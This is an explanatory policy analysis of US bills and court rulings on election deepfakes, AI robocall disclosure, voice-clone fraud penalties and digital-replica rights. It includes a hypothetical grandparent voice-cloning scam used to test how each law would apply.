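A California law let anyone who received a deceptive fake of a candidate sue over it, if the fake was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. It also required satirists to label their work. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025. Because the law singled out speech by subject, viewpoint and speaker, California had to show that it was using the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. The judge accepted that election deepfakes are a real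 danger and that the state had a compelling interest in fighting them, but he found the law far too broad. He suggested that California could instead ban only false speech that actually interferes with voting, ban only false statements about when and where to vote, or allow only candidates who had suffered harm to sue.

Hawaii made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive election media without a disclaimer. One challenger, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing Josh Green, the state's Democratic governor, and refused to label it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii explained in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026) that the label on an image had to be at least as large as the largest text in it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked the law, finding that it "discriminates based on content and speaker".

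The Montana case is the most awkward for H.R. 5272, because Montana's law also exempted satire. A political committee had mailed doctored pictures of politicians holding pride flags, and some of the politicians filed complaints. *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the state's campaign regulator dismissed the complaints in August 2026, finding the mailers "humorous or outlandish" enough to be satire. In September a judge still found that the law probably violated the First Amendment. The order is preliminary and protects only the committee and its organizer, according to *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026). Even so, it shows that a satire exemption does not make a law safe from a First Amendment challenge. The complaints were dismissed under the exemption, but the committee still had to go through a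 complaint process that could deter other satirists.

H.R. 5272 avoids several of the faults in these laws. Only candidates can sue, which is close to one of the California judge's suggestions. The bill doesn't require labels on satire. Its ban covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, so it doesn't favor one viewpoint. The high standard of proof also gives speakers some protection.

H.R. 5272 singles out speech about candidates and gives news organizations special terms, so a court would probably apply the same strict test. A candidate would not have to show that the fake deceived any voter or did any harm. The California judge held that even an intent to deceive and manipulate voters was not enough by itself to take speech outside the First Amendment's protection, and the bill requires less than that. The defamation clause adds to the problem because it would treat even a fake that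 made a candidate look heroic as defamation per se. District court rulings don't bind other judges, but the bill could easily fail if a court followed this reasoning. Requiring proof of actual harm would improve its chances.

The AI Ads Act is initially easier to defend against a free speech challenge because fraud has long been an exception to free speech protection. The California judge objected to a law that punished only harmful fakes, so removing the "damaging" requirement would make the ban more even-handed by covering harmless impersonation too. But it would also make the banned conduct less like ordinary fraud, which involves a victim who relied on the lie or suffered from it.

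The bill has no parody exception either. Christopher Kohls, who brought the California case, had made an AI parody video attacking Kamala Harris. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in that way "should be illegal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Section 322 doesn't currently restrict someone like Kohls unless he raises money in a candidate's name. The AI Ads Act would, and his defense would be that he didn't act "fraudulently", because a person who expects the audience to get the joke is not committing fraud. That defense should usually succeed. But people do mistake satire for news, as they have with The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that joined the California and Hawaii cases. A one-line exception like the one in H.R. 5272 would give satirists more certainty and barely weaken the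 bill.

Supporters of the AI Ads Act stress that it is modest. Schiff called it "the lowest hanging fruit", which is fair, since the bill mostly extends an old ban to new people. In the 2026 release, Holman added that some 30 states had passed laws against deepfakes in their own elections. That shows demand for such laws, but after the rulings in California, Hawaii and Montana, it is weak evidence that they are constitutional.

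A better reply is that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter them with more speech, the usual remedy for false speech. California's expert testified to this, but the judge was unpersuaded because the other side had evidence that crowdsourced fact-checks already worked at scale, and the state had not shown that such alternatives would fail. Congress could try to gather stronger evidence before passing a federal ban.

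Joe Morelle's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9922, would require labels on political ads that use generative AI, a milder option than a ban. Fitzpatrick was not an original cosponsor.

### Guidelines for election offices

H.R. 8353, Chrissy Houlahan's bill, raised no such free speech problem because it would not have restricted what anyone says. The Election Assistance Commission would have consulted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that sets technical standards, on the commission's voluntary guidelines for election offices. Rep. Brian Fitzpatrick's office said in *Fitzpatrick, Houlahan, Lamborn, Spanberger Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Elections* that the guidelines would cover the uses and risks of AI in running elections, cybersecurity, and how offices should respond when AI-generated material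 interferes with accurate information about voting.

The guidelines would help election offices correct fakes quickly, which neither ban does well. If a fake recording gives the wrong closing time for polling places, a county clerk needs to correct it within hours, long before a court or the FEC could act. The clerk could consult the guidelines on whom to call and how to reach voters. But offices would not have to follow them, and the bill offered no money to help small offices do so.

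The commission would have had 60 days from enactment to issue the guidelines. For that deadline to fall by election day in 2024, the bill would have had to become law by 6 September, about four months after Houlahan introduced it.

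## Disclosure and penalties for cloned voices, and the bills on likeness and fraud

Scammers can copy a person's voice from clips found online and use the copy in phone calls. The QUIET Act (H.R. 1027), which Fitzpatrick cosponsored, would require callers to tell the people they call when they are using AI to sound human, and it would double the maximum fines for AI impersonation. The NO FAKES Act would give rights to people whose voices are copied, but Fitzpatrick does not appear to have signed on to it.

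### What the QUIET Act would require

Eric Sorensen, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the QUIET Act on 5 February 2025. The official text names one original cosponsor, the Arizona Republican Juan Ciscomani, so Fitzpatrick must have signed on later. LegiPlex's *Us Congress House Bill HB1027* lists six cosponsors, of whom only Fitzpatrick and Ciscomani are Republicans. Ciscomani presents the bill as joint work with Sorensen and does not mention Fitzpatrick in *Ciscomani, Sorensen Lead Effort to Crack Down on Artificial Intelligence Robocalls* (Office of Rep. Juan Ciscomani, 2025).

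The disclosure rule requires anyone who makes a robocall and "uses artificial intelligence to emulate a human being" to say at the start of the call or text that AI is in use, but the caller does not have to say whose voice it is.

The bill defines "robocall" broadly. It covers two kinds of call or text:

- those from equipment that contacts stored, random or sequential numbers without substantial human intervention;
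- those that use an artificial or prerecorded voice or an "artificially generated message", even if a person dialed the number by hand.

Most voice clones would fall under the second part. The bill excludes calls that need substantial human intervention from the first part only, although its official summary describes them as excluded altogether.

The bill would double the maximum civil and criminal fines for violating section 227 of the Communications Act, which contains most federal robocall law, when the caller uses AI to impersonate a person or organization. The caller must also intend to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The cap on the criminal fine for faking a caller ID, for example, would generally rise from $10,000 to $20,000 per violation, but the bill adds no prison time.

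The higher maximum penalty would apply only when the impersonation accompanied another violation of section 227, so impersonation would not become an offense in itself. Failing to disclose the use of AI would be such a violation, so the disclosure rule could help punish scammers even though they would not obey it.

### Robocall law and the 2024 ruling

Much of what the bill targets is already illegal. According to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024), the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) generally forbids calling mobile phones with an autodialer "or an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. An autodialer is equipment that stores or generates numbers at random or in sequence and dials them.

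On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone service, announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) (FCC (2024)). According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the law's restrictions still apply when a live agent operates the voice to make it seem that he or she is speaking.

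Sorensen introduced the first version of his bill, H.R. 7123, ten days before that announcement. The 2025 text repeats that version almost word for word, so the bill now adds less to the law than it did when he wrote it.

It would still fill a gap in current rules, which require an automated message to identify the caller but not to mention AI. A bank can therefore lawfully use an AI voice, without disclosing it, to call a customer who has agreed to automated calls.

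The FCC proposed its own rules, in a notice published in September 2024, to define AI-generated calls and require disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), which covers FCC action up to May 2026, describes the February 2024 ruling but no final disclosure rule.

Since then the FCC has put more pressure on phone companies. In August 2024, Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million for carrying robocalls with a cloned voice in New Hampshire, in a case about election interference. The settlement was based on rules for verifying caller ID, not on the ruling about AI voices. In April 2026, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr complained that some providers were doing too little to vet their customers (Carr, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*), and the agency asked what information they should have to collect. In July it took up further proposals, on the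 registry where providers certify their efforts against robocalls (Carr).

Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* reports that the FCC has suggested it may no longer need older telemarketing rules, including one that bars callers from abandoning more than 3% of their calls.

### A call from a cloned grandchild

Suppose a man finds videos of a college student online and uses them to clone the student's voice. He calls the student's grandmother on her mobile phone, puts a false number on her caller ID, and types what he wants the clone to say. The voice tells her that the police have arrested her grandson and that he needs $9,000 for bail.

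The man has already broken at least three federal laws. Lying over the phone to get money is wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. He also violated the TCPA by using an artificial voice without her consent, and the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 by using a false number to defraud her.

The Congressional Research Service disagrees about the second of these, arguing that a cloned-voice call is not legally a robocall unless the caller also uses an autodialer, which is unlikely in a scam aimed at one person. This reading seems inconsistent with the word "or" in the 1991 law and with the FCC's position on live agents. The QUIET Act's definition would help, at least for the act's own disclosure rule, because the definition's second part clearly doesn't depend on how the caller dialed.

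The disclosure rule would require the man to tell her at the start of the call that he is using AI. Telling her would probably ruin the scam, so he will say nothing and she will get no warning. The rule might even mislead her, since people who get used to hearing honest callers disclose AI may take silence as a sign that a voice is real. The rule would give the FCC one more violation to pursue, for which it would have to prove that the voice was AI but not that she hadn't consented. Nothing in the bill would apply if the man had put on a young voice himself, as scammers did long before cloning.

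The higher penalty would add as much as $10,000 to the caller's criminal fine for the false number. That is unlikely to deter someone who already risks 20 years in prison. It could matter more to a gang that makes thousands of calls, because the fine applies to each violation.

Doubling a fine also does little if the government can't collect it. The FCC has to refer unpaid fines to the Justice Department, and the Congressional Research Service found that the department had actively pursued only two of the nine cases referred between January 2018 and November 2023. Neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023. In one 2024 case, a company agreed to a $10 million penalty and then didn't have to pay because it had no money. An earlier Senate bill, the FCC Legal Enforcement Act, would have let the FCC sue for the money itself if the Justice Department did not act in time. That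 would probably deter scammers more than a higher maximum fine.

Phone companies can't easily stop a call like this one either. Their authentication system checks whether the number on the caller ID is genuine, so it might catch the false number, but it can't detect a cloned voice.

### How much impersonation costs

Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to FTC data cited by the Congressional Research Service. The figure excludes unreported losses and does not separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. These scammers most often made contact by automated text, which suggests that a cloned voice was not the typical method.

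*Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026), from a July 2026 House hearing on the QUIET Act, cites a Gallup survey that put losses much higher, at about $68 billion in 2025. That figure is an estimate rather than an official count, and it covers scams of every kind.

### The case against a disclosure rule

Kevin Rupy is a telecommunications lawyer who helped develop the industry group that traces illegal calls to their source. He told the House subcommittee that the QUIET Act would "only burden legitimate communications" and would not slow illegal callers. In his view, robocall law is already so complex that honest businesses risk expensive lawsuits when they phone their customers, while criminals ignore it. He asked Congress to go after the criminals directly.

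Rupy is right about the disclosure rule, as the grandmother's case shows, but his criticism doesn't apply to the penalty provision. That provision covers only people who impersonate someone to defraud or do harm, the same people he wants Congress to pursue. His point about lawsuits is also weaker than it seems, because the TCPA lets recipients sue over specific parts of section 227, and the QUIET Act would put its disclosure rule in a new part with no right to sue.

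Enforcement has worked well against mass campaigns. Rupy's best example is a scam that made more than 5 billion calls about car warranties in three months of 2021. When the FCC ordered phone companies to act against those calls, they fell by 80% within 24 hours. But a single call to one grandmother doesn't create a mass-calling pattern to detect, and Rupy warned that scammers are moving toward more targeted schemes.

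AARP, which represents older Americans, supports the bill. In a release from Rep. Eric Sorensen's office, AARP senior vice president Bill Sweeney said that people "should not have to wonder" whether a voice is a loved one in distress or an AI fake. A rule that only honest callers follow can't give people that confidence. Its more modest benefit is that a patient who gets a call from a clinic's AI scheduler would know at once that it was a machine, and the clinic would need only a sentence to say so.

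The bill has no exceptions, but it should have at least one, for people who have lost the ability to speak and use a synthetic version of their own voice. Read literally, the bill would make them disclose that they were using AI every time they phoned a friend. The FCC's 2024 proposal included steps to protect AI that helps people with disabilities use the phone.

### The committee record

The QUIET Act had its hearing on 22 July 2026, more than 17 months after it was introduced. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Hudson Announce Hearing on Protecting Communications Networks* (2026) lists it as one of six bills on the agenda. Legis1 reports that during the hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Hudson, received a robocall offering him a $45,000 loan.

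The subcommittee advanced six bills on 1 September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Subcommittee Advances Broadband Bills* (2026). Five came from the July hearing and the sixth was about satellites. The QUIET Act was the only bill from the hearing not on the agenda in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Hudson Announce C&T Subcommittee Markup of Six Bills* (2026), which gives no reason.

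The other robocall bill, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, did advance. It would set up a task force on illegal calls from overseas and let the FCC require phone companies to post a bond of up to $100,000. Unlike the QUIET Act, it puts pressure on companies the government can find.

John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote a nearly identical Senate companion and introduced it as S. 3354 on 4 December 2025. It has moved no further than the House bill, with no recorded action since it went to the Commerce Committee.

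### A right over one's own voice and face

The QUIET Act would not help the student whose voice the scammer cloned. The NO FAKES Act would give people a right to control digital replicas of themselves, meaning realistic computer-made copies of their voice or appearance. But it probably wouldn't help the student in this case either, because it mainly targets people who share replicas publicly and companies whose products exist to make unauthorized ones.

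Under the 2026 version, according to PRIA's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a living person could license replicas in writing for up to ten years at a time, and heirs could keep the right for up to 70 years after death. Platforms would have to remove an unauthorized replica after a valid notice. If the person who posted it objected, the platform would have to restore it in 14 days unless the right holder sued. Under the 2025 version, according to PRIA's *NO FAKES Act of 2025*, the person who posted the replica had to go to court to get it restored. Fixed damages in the 2026 version would be $5,000 per work for individuals, $25,000 for platforms that tried in good faith to comply, and up to $750,000 in the most serious cases. The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody unless the replica is sexually explicit.

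Salazar, the House sponsor, had proposed a similar right in January 2024 in the No AI FRAUD Act, which dealt with likeness rather than fraud despite its name. The current bill is the fourth version of NO FAKES in about three years, counting a 2023 draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. There is no sign of a floor vote in either chamber since then. The House bill, H.R. 8915, went to the House Judiciary Committee on 20 May and had gone no further by August.

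The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the bill. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that it would add "another layer of internet censorship" instead of dealing with the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The new restoration rule, a safeguard that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks, addresses part of that objection. But a lawful parody could still disappear for two weeks, and a joke about the news may be out of date by then.

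Fitzpatrick was not among the original cosponsors listed in U.S. Congress' *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), and he was still not on the August list in BillTrack50's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*. He was also not among the ten cosponsors listed in March 2026 for the previous version, H.R. 2794.

### Two bills on AI fraud

Two more bills deal with fraud itself. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would allow longer sentences for fraud committed with AI, and the AI Fraud Accountability Act would create a new offense of digital impersonation. Prosecutors could already charge the man who posed as the grandson with fraud if they caught him. The bills would expose him to a longer sentence and an additional charge, but they would not make him easier to find. There is no sign that Fitzpatrick signed on to either bill.
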